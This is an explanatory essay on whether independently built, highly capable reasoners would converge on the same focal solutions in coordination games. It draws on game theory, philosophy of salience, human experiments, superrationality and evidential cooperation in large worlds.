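# Whether highly capable reasoners would converge on the same focal solutions

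## What it would mean for reasoners to converge

Two people who cannot communicate must each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize only if the numbers match. The economist Thomas Schelling popularized problems of this kind. Two people who answered at random would match one time in a hundred, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

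Standard game theory does not predict this. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Every matching pair of numbers qualifies, since a player whose partner says 37 does best by also saying 37. The game therefore has a hundred equilibria with equal payoffs, so the payoffs give players no reason to choose 50 over 37.

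Artificial agents can face the same difficulty. Aharon and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue operation in which a human commander, autonomous drones and planning software must settle on a rendezvous point under time pressure. Several places would do, provided that everyone goes to the same one. One might naturally hope that very capable reasoners would manage this without help, even if different people built them and they had never communicated. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on what "converging" means.

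The number problem is a pure coordination game, in which the players want the same thing and succeed only by making matching choices. A focal point, or Schelling point, is a solution that players choose because it stands out and because each expects the others to see that it does. An option is salient to a reasoner if it stands out to that reasoner from the other options. A number can be salient without being focal. For example, 23 may stand out to someone born on the 23rd, but she has no reason to think it stands out to a stranger, so if she is sensible she will choose another number.

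Aharon and colleagues formalise the idea with a salience function, which assigns each equilibrium of a game a number measuring how strongly it stands out to a player. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest number. Players with different functions may have different focal equilibria, and even players with the same function may fail to coordinate if two options, such as 1 and 100, tie for the highest number and the players have no common way of breaking the tie. Guaranteeing a unique focal point therefore requires assuming a good deal about what the players share, which does not follow from each of them being clever.

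A convention is more durable. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed conventions as regularities of behaviour that solve a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right, when another regularity would have worked as well. People conform because they expect others to, and they would have followed the alternative had they expected that instead. A matching answer in a single round of the number problem is not a convention in this sense, because the problem doesn't recur, but the players may use conventions to find it. For example, 100 looks round to people who count in tens, while 64 would look rounder to someone who grew up writing numbers in base two.

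A canonical convention would be one that every sufficiently capable reasoner would arrive at independently. This idea is in tension with Lewis's definition, which requires that some other regularity would have served equally well. If no convention works better than the alternatives, something else must explain why every reasoner arrives at the same one. Possible explanations include rationality itself, the knowledge that one's partner reasons in the same way, shared norms of fairness, simplicity, and shared training data.

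### Agreement on a truth, on a choice, on a procedure

People use "convergence" to mean that reasoners find the same truth, that they choose the same one of several equally good solutions, or that they use the same procedure for choosing. Evidence for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

Using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for making the same choice. Two players can both answer 100 even if one was looking for the largest number and the other for the roundest. Two players who both decide to say the first number that comes to mind may well answer 7 and 50.

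Agreement on a truth is the easiest of these to document among AI systems, and an unusually clean case occurred in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$.

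Models at two rival AI companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time $(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. That exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for large enough formulas the running time is below $2^{cn}$ for any constant $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. An internal Claude model found the core of that result on October 16 with no human input, and Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. The dates fit that description, since the reference list of *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives October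 17 for the first version of OpenAI's paper and October 26 for Anthropic's.

The two models' algorithms look alike from the outside. Both are deterministic, meaning that they make no random choices, and both count the satisfying assignments instead of merely detecting one. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) notes the counting in OpenAI's algorithm, and Anthropic reports the same of its own model's algorithm. Counting is the harder task, and neither model needed to do it to refute the hypothesis, so the overlap is a mild hint that the models had related ideas. But these descriptions cover only what the algorithms accomplish, and two quite different constructions could fit them. The theorem also doesn't require a particular construction. OpenAI's paper contains two versions of the algorithm, and Szeider calculates that one is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer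 than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, the other on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that, according to Computational Complexity, are simpler but don't achieve the best bounds.

Even if the two constructions turned out to be identical line by line, they would be poor evidence about the number problem. The hypothesis was false before either model examined it, and a bad proof fails no matter who else believes it. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and that check doesn't depend on what the other company found. Each model would have been just as right if the other had never existed, whereas someone who answers 50 in the number problem is right only if the partner answers 50 too. In mathematics, the facts lead separate reasoners to the same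 answer, but a pure coordination game has no right answer until the players have chosen.

Naming the replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a small example of a choice that no truth settles. Theorists had derived hundreds of results from ETH, and after its refutation they wanted another hypothesis to use in its place. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that two candidates are equivalent: the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, and the more recent Weak ETH, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Anyone who follows the proof will accept that the two are either both true or both false. Settling on one name would still help researchers find and cite one another's work, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer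 either name, and the paper's title is partly an attempt to get them to choose SH.

### Why strong play in chess and go is weak evidence

Game-playing programs seem at first to be better evidence, because they make choices as well as discoveries. Several of the strongest learned by self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself. The term also refers to the score the agent gets with those copies. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) credit variations of self-play with superhuman performance in chess, go and poker in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. This success might suggest that separate training runs arrive at the same correct way of playing.

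Separate training runs for chess or go may or may not converge on the same style of play, and their success does not depend on it. Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John Nash showed in 1951 that optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable. Let $v$ be the value of the game, the average result for the first player when both sides play optimally. Suppose one training run produces the optimal pair of strategies $(x, y)$, another produces the optimal pair $(x', y')$, and $x$ is then played against $y'$. Because $x$ is optimal, it guarantees the first player an average of at least $v$ against any opponent. Because $y'$ is optimal, it holds the first player to an average of at most $v$. The average result is therefore exactly $v$, whether or not the two runs converged on the same style.

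(The guarantee covers optimal opponents only, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. Against a weak player, one optimal strategy may win by more than another.)

In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward, the argument breaks down at its first step, because a strategy that is part of a best possible pair does not guarantee a good payoff by itself. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with robots that must avoid colliding. Two robots heading towards each other are equally safe if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. Each training run of self-play finds one of these solutions at random and yields a pair of robots that never crash into each other. But when a robot from one run meets a robot from another, they crash half the time, even though each is perfect by the standard of its own training.

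Researchers call this second kind of test, which pairs agents from separate training runs, cross-play, and they use the same term for the score those agents get together. If a safe pass counts as 1 and a crash as 0, the robots average 1 in self-play and ½ in cross-play. Anyone making a claim about convergence has to explain or deny the gap between these scores, and its size can't be inferred from the self-play score alone. The robots also show that agents can share a procedure without agreeing on a choice, since both runs used the same training method and it left the direction open. Researchers have found similar gaps in more complex settings, of which the cooperative card game Hanabi is the best studied.

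Zero-shot coordination is coordinating with a partner one has never met or practised with. In the version that Treutlein and colleagues analyse, the players may agree in advance on a common learning algorithm, which makes the problem a little easier than it sounds. They then train separately and may not adjust to one another during training.

### Counting matches

Cross-play scores suit agents that act over many steps. For a single question put to many players, a simpler measure is the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If $n$ players answer, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, the index is

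$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to draw one player and then a different one. Each term of the numerator counts the draws in which both players chose option $j$.

Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers. The index is then $\frac{6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} = \frac{36}{90} = 0.4$. Although a majority gave the same answer, two players drawn at random would match only 40% of the time.

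Whether 0.4 is a good score depends on the number of options. Random choice among three options gives an index of about 0.33, so the ten players would barely beat chance. Random choice among a hundred numbers gives about 0.01, so 0.4 would be far above chance. Aharon and colleagues therefore also report a normalised index, the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, for which random choice gives about 1. The same ten players would score 1.2 with three options and 40 with a hundred.

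The index can overstate convergence between reasoners of different origins because it also counts matches between copies of the same system. If five copies of one system all answer 50 and five copies of another all answer 7, the index is $(20 + 20)/90$, or about 0.44, which is higher than in the 6–3–1 split, even though the two systems never match each other. Only a count restricted to pairs of different origin, the counterpart of cross-play, would show this failure to converge.

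### The claim

The claim is that independently built, capable systems would coordinate by default, without practice, messages or an agreed standard. Any of these three would make coordination easier. Two agents that can practise will usually find a matching choice by chance and then stick to it. One message ("I shall say 50") solves the number problem. A standard that everyone has adopted beforehand, such as a rule of the road or the common learning algorithm that zero-shot coordination allows, is already a product of coordination, so anyone who relies on one to argue for the claim is assuming part of the conclusion.

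For the claim of convergence to be useful in practice, systems from different builders would have to match each other nearly as dependably as copies of one system do, and on more than a few familiar puzzles. Beating chance would not be enough, since people beat chance at the number problem, but not by enough for two strangers to rely on it. Aharon and colleagues warn that even individually competent language models may fail to coordinate if they encode different notions of salience.

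The claim also has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, the capable systems that people actually build would tend to choose the same solutions for any reason, including having learned from the same human text. On the stronger reading, capability itself would lead reasoners to the same solutions, even if their histories were entirely different. Only the stronger reading implies canonical conventions. A hundred systems that all answer 50 would support the weaker reading, but they would be little evidence for the stronger one if they had all learned from the same books.

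## Whether rationality alone can pick out a focal point

If choosing the salient option were part of being rational, capable reasoners would all choose it without needing a shared history, just as they all accept a valid proof. Many philosophers have assumed something like this. On their view, if nothing else favours one option over another and one of them plainly stands out, that is a reason to choose it.

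Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argued that rationality alone cannot pick out a focal point. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If both press the same colour, they go free. Otherwise they die. Before they choose, both hear a radio report that the President's birthday party will have red tablecloths, waiters in red jackets and only red food. Red now stands out to both, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

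Gilbert makes all the usual game-theoretic assumptions about Sally and Joe. They reason without mistakes, act on the balance of reasons, and want to live. All of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Sally can see that she should press red if Joe will. Joe, being rational, will press red if he expects Sally to. To find out whether he expects that, Sally has to work out what he can infer about her own choice, which is what she was trying to decide. More intelligence would let her repeat this reasoning more times, but her choice would still depend on Joe's, and his on hers. Switching to probabilities doesn't help, because she would need a reason to think Joe is more likely to press red than blue.

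People tend to choose what stands out, so Sally can expect Joe to, and Gilbert agrees that this would give her a reason to press red. But this tendency is a fact about human beings, and Sally could not have derived it from Joe's rationality. In another version of the story, the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red then stands out even more, but pressing it would be foolish.

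The philosopher Jane Heal argued that both players have good reason to choose the salient option because it is the only way, or at least the most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert answers that if the players, Sally and Joe, both pressed blue, a non-salient option, they would go free just as surely. She concedes that if anything can help them, it is salience, but says it doesn't follow that salience does help.

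### Gauthier's attempt to restate the problem

Gauthier had already published a more ingenious defence in *Coordination* (1975). He imagines two friends in 1910, one travelling from Leicester to London and the other having promised to meet the train. They realise too late that two trains from Leicester arrive at five past twelve, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Either station would do, so we can give each friend a payoff of 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The Midland train is the salient one because the Midland ran the more frequent service.

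Gauthier accepted that the Midland's prominence gives the friends no direct reason to choose it, because it doesn't change how much they value any outcome. He also thought it illegitimate to add a principle that simply tells people to choose the salient outcome, since such a principle would not rest on the utilities of their actions' consequences. His solution was for the friends to redescribe their options. Each can either seek the salient station or ignore salience and pick a station at random, and the payoffs, which are the same for both friends, become:

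| | Friend seeks salience | Friend ignores salience |
|---|---|---|
| You seek salience | 5 | 2.5 |
| You ignore salience | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Now one equilibrium is better for both players than any other. Under Gauthier's "principle of coordination", players should do their part in such an equilibrium, so both go to St Pancras. Seeking salience also looks safe, because in this table it never yields a lower payoff than ignoring salience.

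Going to St Pancras looks safe only because the table omits the option of going to Marylebone on purpose. A friend can still do that, in which case going to St Pancras has a payoff of 0. Robert Sugden points out in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that nobody in the redescribed game can deliberately meet at Marylebone. Redescribing the game could also favour Marylebone, since the numbers in the table would be identical if the options were "seek the quieter railway" and "ignore quietness".

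Gauthier would say that the friends must use salience, since they have to find the same characteristic independently. Gilbert replies that both friends would also have to redescribe the problem. Each has a reason to adopt the new description only if the other will, so the regress they faced in choosing a station starts again in choosing a description. One friend's adopting it can't make the other adopt it, so neither has a reason to go first, even though all would go well if both did. Superrationality, the idea that reasoners who know they reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them, is an attempt to resist this last step.

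### When one answer is obviously better

Gauthier's principle of coordination is harder to defend than it looks. The simplest test is Hi-Lo, a game in which two players each choose High or Low. Each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

Hardly anyone hesitates over this game, but both players choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium. If $q$ is the probability that your partner chooses High, your expected payoff is $2q$ from High and $1-q$ from Low, so High is better when $q > 1/3$. Your partner's rationality doesn't imply that $q$ exceeds 1/3. A rational partner who was convinced that you would choose Low would also choose Low, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out that belief.

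Sugden credits the philosopher David Hodgson with first noticing the puzzle, in 1967, and illustrates it with two footballers. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left and an 11% chance if both go right. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is a good move only if his teammate does too, and that the coach has given the teammate no reason to go right either. The objection would be absurd in a real match, but the coach cannot answer it as long as each player asks only what he should do given what the other will do.

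If you have no idea what your partner will do, you might set $q$ at 1/2, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low ½. You would then choose correctly but from a false belief, because a partner who reasoned the same way would always choose High. Gilbert noticed a similar problem in Lewis's suggestion that each player might choose the salient option because she expects the others to fall back on it as a last resort. Everyone would then be acting on reasons while believing that everyone else was acting on impulse. Setting $q$ at 1/2 also suggests a method that doesn't help in the number problem, because all hundred answers do equally well against a partner who chooses at random.

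The first account also seems to describe people poorly. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) devised games in which the best replies to random play differ from the choices that would be best for the players as a group, and their results did not fit that account.

### What the repairs take for granted

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to give every game a single rational solution in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their theory first applies payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for every player and so selects High in Hi-Lo. If payoff dominance doesn't single out an equilibrium, the theory applies risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do.

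The order of these criteria matters. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose A, a player who chooses A alone gets 0, and a player who chooses B gets 8 whatever the other does. Payoff dominance selects A. But A is worth choosing only if you are more than 80% sure that your partner will choose it too, and risk dominance selects B. The 1988 theory puts payoff dominance first. Harsanyi dropped that criterion in a new theory in 1995, so a player who followed the older theory could choose A and get 0 because a partner who followed the newer one chose B. It would be odd to blame this mismatch on either player's lack of intelligence.

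Sugden describes a tradition in game theory of imagining an "authoritative book" that tells every player what rationality requires in every game. Many different books would meet the usual consistency conditions. Unless someone can show that rationality singles out one of them, theorists must assume that the players all own the same one.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives the same solution to games that differ only in the names of the options. The only solution it can give to the number problem is therefore a random choice, however much computing power the players have.

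Schelling thought this was a good reason to reject such theories, because he believed a normative theory should do at least as well as people manage without it. Sugden reads him as arguing pragmatically that, since people already favour salient options, a person benefits from doing the same, and benefits more as more people do it. This is good advice for Sally and Joe, but it relies on a tendency that their population already has. Two reasoners from populations with no known tendency in common could not use it.

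A player who uses *team reasoning* instead asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her part in it. Hodgson pioneered the approach, and Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed it. It solves Hi-Lo immediately, because the best combination is for both players to choose High. Sugden argues that team reasoning is rational, though not in the sense that standard game theory describes.

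If he is right, very different reasoners could converge without a common culture in at least one class of problems, including some less obvious than Hi-Lo. Suppose that matching on any of three options pays 10, and matching on a fourth pays 9. Players who each pick one of the three at random will match a third of the time and average about 3.3, whereas players who both choose the fourth are certain to get 9. The smallest prize stands out because of the payoffs alone. A good team reasoner should see that it is the best choice, and more intelligence would plausibly help.

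Team reasoning requires the players to think of themselves as one team, rank the outcomes in the same way and be confident that their partner is doing the same. A player who does her part while her partner reasons differently may get nothing. Team reasoning by itself also doesn't solve the number problem, since "What should we do?" has a hundred equally good answers.

A third repair, *cognitive hierarchy theory*, drops the assumption that everyone reasons equally deeply. Players at level 0 choose on impulse, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to a mixture of the levels below them, so the regress ends at level 0. If players at level 0 say 7 more often than any other number, everyone at level 1 will say 7, and so will everyone above them.

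Players must share the same assumption about level 0, the impulsive choice from which their reasoning starts, because further reasoning doesn't correct a difference there. Suppose that one builder's systems pick 7 on impulse 60% of the time and 1 the other 40%, while another builder's systems do the reverse. If two systems from different builders act on impulse, they match $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of the time. If each instead reasons one step further and assumes its own impulses are typical, the first always picks 7 and the second always picks 1, so they never match. More steps don't help as long as each keeps its own assumption about level 0. Researchers who train Hanabi agents with this kind of level-by-level reasoning avoid the problem by fixing the same level 0 for every agent. Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain in coordination from giving language models more reasoning.

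### What the players notice

Team reasoning can take labels into account once it is clear which labels the players have in mind. Bacharach's variable frame theory addresses which labels those are. In this theory, a player's frame is the set of features and labels she has in mind when she considers the options, and she can deliberately choose an option only under a description that her frame contains.

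Sugden explains the idea with a picture of nine triangles and one circle. Two players must each mark one object, and they win if they mark the same one. If the triangles all look alike, a player has no description that singles out a particular triangle. She can pick any object, pick any triangle, or choose the circle. If her partner does the same, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively. Describing the options this way turns a game with ten apparently equally good solutions into a version of Hi-Lo, and team reasoners will choose the circle.

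The problem is more complicated when players may notice different things. Suppose there are twenty blocks, of which two are red and the rest are plain, but one of the plain blocks has a faint mark. A player who misses the mark can do no better than pick a red block, which gives a match half the time if her partner also picks red. A player who notices the mark thinks her partner will notice it with probability $p$. By her estimate, she will match with probability $p$ if players who see the mark choose it, and with probability 1/2 if everyone picks red, so the mark is better when $p$ exceeds 1/2.

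So far, sharper perception seems to help, since it raises $p$. But players who miss the mark are still picking red blocks, and they now fail whenever their partner has seen it. If each player notices the mark independently with probability $p$, the chance that the pair match is

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2.$$

The first term covers pairs who both see the mark, and the second covers pairs who both miss it and happen to pick the same red block. When $p$ is 0.6, the total is $0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44$, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by ignoring the mark. The pair gains only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. Players who switch to the mark after a modest improvement in eyesight, say from 0.4 to 0.6, can therefore coordinate less often than they did before. They match about 82% of the time when $p$ is 0.9, and always when it is 1.

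Noticing more can also make it harder to match. Suppose both players notice five blocks, each unique in a different way and all equally striking. If they choose among them, they match only one time in five, so they would do better to choose from the red pair. Without the red pair, these descriptions would give them at best a 1/5 chance, whereas two less perceptive players who both noticed the same one of the five, and nothing else, would match every time. Players who could tell all twenty blocks apart and found them equally striking would be back to a 1/20 chance.

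Players could break the tie with a rule such as "take the leftmost". But a clever player can think of many such rules, and she then has to guess which one her partner has thought of. Intelligence doesn't ensure that both players rank the rules in the same order.

### What people do

People are much better at these problems than the regress implies. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked two groups the same open-ended questions. The 88 people in the first group could answer as they liked, while the 90 in the second tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Asked for a day of the year, about 6% of the first group said 25 December, compared with 44% of the second. Asked for a positive number, the first group most often said 7 (11%), while the second most often said 1 (40%). The most common colour was blue in the first group (39%) and red in the second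 (59%).

These changes count against the simplest version of the idea that people just follow an impulse and assume that others share it. If they did, the people who wanted to match should have said 7 and blue, but they evidently looked for something else. They did better at matching, but still often failed. With 44% naming 25 December, two people from the group would both name it about one time in five.

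The experiment leaves open what the matchers were doing. They might have been looking for the answer that would work best for both, as team reasoning says, or they might have guessed wrongly about what comes to other people's minds. To separate these possibilities, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, added a third task, guessing what another participant would pick. On 14 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and another 14 in Nottingham, some participants picked an answer, some guessed, and some tried to coordinate. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, people trying to coordinate should choose much as the guessers do, because they only need to guess what their partner would be inclined to pick. If they settle on an option that few people pick and few expect others to pick, team reasoning is the better explanation.

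One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues reanalysed the human answers and found that people in Amsterdam relied more on extreme options when picking or guessing and moved towards a different kind of option when coordinating, as team reasoning predicts. So even humans with similar educations seem to switch methods for finding focal points depending on the questions, which weakens the case that reasoners will converge because there is one rational procedure to find.

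People's success is also fragile. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested mixed-motive problems, in which players want to match but have slightly different preferences about where. In one scenario, from the paper's web appendix, people imagine that they and a University of Chicago student must each choose between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. In another game, the options were X and Y, with X the more salient label. When both players would get $5 for any match, 76% chose X. In the other versions, matching on X paid the second player slightly more than the first, and matching on Y did the reverse.

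| Smaller and larger prize for a match | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to push coordination below the 50% that players would have got by tossing coins. Most people in that version chose the option better for their partner, so they often failed to match. With larger differences, most chose the option better for themselves.

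Reasoning in levels can explain both patterns. Suppose you expect your partner to go for the larger prize with probability 0.53. When the prizes are $5 and $5.10, giving way is worth $0.53 \times 5 = 2.65$ dollars on average and holding out is worth $0.47 \times 5.10 \approx 2.40$, so you give way. When the larger prize is $6, holding out is worth 2.82, so you hold out. Your partner makes the same calculation, so you fail to coordinate in both cases. Each of you has responded sensibly to a less thoughtful partner than the one you have. Two team reasoners would both choose X, because it is still the more salient label and the total payout is the same at either option.

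Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the stakes, which helps test whether these players thought too little because they were playing for only a few dollars. Higher stakes led more people to coordinate on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when the payoffs were unequal.

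## The superrationality argument

Gilbert's last objection to Gauthier was that one friend can't make the other adopt a description by adopting it herself. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter agreed that our choices can't affect other people's in this way, but he thought that if two people reason alike, each can find out what the other will do by working out what to do herself. In *Sanity and Survival* (1985), he called reasoners superrational if they rely on one another's rationality in this way and know that the others do too.

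He tried the idea on 20 friends in 1983, using a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each friend gave him a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which counted as a move against each of the other 19. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

If $k$ of the other 19 players cooperate, cooperating pays $3k$ dollars and defecting pays $5k + (19-k)$, which is $19 + k$ more. Defecting is therefore better whatever the others do. Yet each player gets $57 if all 20 cooperate and only $19 if all 20 defect.

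Hofstadter's argument for cooperating runs as follows:

1. Reasoning alone settles what a rational player should do in this game.
2. All the players face the same game and rely on reasoning alone, and they know this about one another.
3. A valid argument compels every rational person who considers it, so all the players will reach the same answer.
4. Either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect, and each player is better off if everyone cooperates. So each should cooperate.

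Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren, a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California, who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she also changes her mind about what the boy wrote, although his paper stays the same. Hofstadter argues that a player who switches from D to C should likewise change her mind about what the others have chosen, even if their answers are already in front of her in sealed envelopes.

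The comparison supports step 3 better than step 4. The girl doesn't find the answer to her sum by asking which number she would like every child to write. Someone who thinks defecting is right because it always gives a higher payoff can accept that all rational players will agree, and conclude that they will all defect. To get from agreement to cooperation, a player must treat what her choice indicates about the others as a reason for making it. *Evidential decision theory* allows this, because it ranks an act by what one should expect to happen given that one performs it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes, so it recommends defecting.

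The superrationality argument relies on good reasoners agreeing, but experts are divided between these theories. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) defends superrationality but cites a survey of philosophers on Newcomb's problem, a standard test case, in which about 30% favoured the causal answer and 20% the rival one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal answer.

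Hofstadter's friends didn't agree either. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. The coordination index for that split is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses. Some of the cooperators had not followed the argument. One tossed a coin, and another said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality more, which might have helped.

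The most instructive answer came from Scott Buresh, who noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate, which was very close to the truth. He then worked out that defecting would pay him about three times as much, and defected. Buresh had used his own mind as a sample of other people's, as Hofstadter wanted, but he did not assume that the others would also make his final calculation.

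### How alike the players must be

Hofstadter's argument assumes the players are certain to make the same choice, but a weaker similarity may be enough to justify cooperating. Let $r$ be the probability that another player makes the same choice as you, and assume $r is the same whichever choice you make. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns an average of $3r$ dollars from each of the others, and defecting earns $r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$. Cooperating is better only if $r$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

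Hi-Lo, where matching on High has twice the payoff of matching on Low, requires much less similarity between the players. High is worth $2r$ and Low is worth $r$, so High is better for any $r$ above zero. Superrationality therefore gives the obvious answer to the puzzle that troubled Hodgson, even for players who are only loosely alike. The calculation assumes that $r$ is the same for both choices, which rules out a partner who has already settled on Low.

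Similarity between reasoners can also do harm. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, imagined 20 people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If all 20 act alike, they do best by refraining. But if each of the other 19 independently refrains with probability $q$, refraining has an expected value of $1000q^{19}$ dollars, which is more than the certain $100 only if $q$ is above about 0.89.

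A player may suspect that one of the others will waver, and so waver slightly herself. If she is typical, the others must all be wavering too, which gives her a much better reason to press. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought bright people would succumb to it faster, so a group of slow thinkers might do better than a group of logicians.

### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. In one of his examples, a player takes her postcard marked C to the post office, where a clerk with an excellent record of predicting these games tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now tells her almost nothing more about theirs, so she has no superrational reason to cooperate. If the clerk tells everyone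 what the others will do, everyone has a reason to defect. Capable reasoners who can predict one another well may therefore have less use for superrationality than ignorant ones. (Oesterheld's remedy is for players to act as they would have committed themselves to acting before they heard the prediction.)

He applies the idea instead to agents too far away for us to observe or affect. The universe, or a larger collection of universes, probably contains many agents who think about such decisions as we do but value different things. Sometimes one of them can do a great deal for the others' values while giving up little by her own. Suppose an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. She can produce one more unit of value by her own standard or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere. If she helps them, that is evidence that similar agents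 in worlds full of suffering are making the corresponding choice in her favour. Researchers now call this *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The agents must also choose a compromise among their different values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this separate problem as a form of bargaining.

The correlations can be weak because so many agents are involved. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

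But weak correlations add up only when each agent's help is worth something by itself. Oesterheld expresses this condition by writing agent $i$'s utility as a sum,

$$u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i,j}(a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is what agent $j$ does and each term depends on only one agent's action. Matching problems violate the condition, because the value of saying 50 depends on what the partner says. If there is a 1% chance that your partner's choice copies yours, and she otherwise picks at random, your chance of matching her in the number problem rises from 1% to about 2%. Having a billion other weakly correlated agents elsewhere doesn't improve it.

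In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler accepts evidential cooperation in theory but argues that it should not change what people do. For two agents' decisions to correlate, he says, they must share a decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. Even a change of mood may break the correlation. He argues that a person's choice after lunch is a much better guide to what she would have chosen before lunch than to what a distant superrational agent with no common origin will choose.

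Common origins shape values as well as reasoning. If they also explain most correlations between agents' choices, the agents whose choices correlate with ours will mostly want what we want, which leaves little to trade. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. He doubts that evidential cooperation can guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either.

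Oesterheld had doubted that only near-copies correlate, because a decision theory is compatible with a very wide range of minds. Agents could share one while differing in their values and in how they estimate probabilities. This shows that correlation across values is possible, but Buhler argues that it takes much more than a shared decision theory. The size of the universe helps if correlations are weak, but less so if we can't tell which agents we correlate with or what they want.

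Players in a pure coordination game already want the same thing, so it doesn't matter if they have nothing to trade. The point about common origins is more damaging, because if correlations come mainly from shared genes, experiences or designs, they would be little evidence that capability itself makes systems agree.

Two agents may also be unable to determine how strongly their choices correlate. Suppose each believes that the other would defect whatever she did. Both defect, as each expected, and neither learns what would have happened if she had cooperated, so the belief can survive any number of encounters. Two other agents who start out believing that their choices match will cooperate, and their experience will also support their belief. All four could agree on every theorem and every observation and still disagree about correlation. In this respect their beliefs about correlation are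 subjective, unlike the answer to a division problem, which anyone can check. Distant agents who never observe each other have even less evidence.

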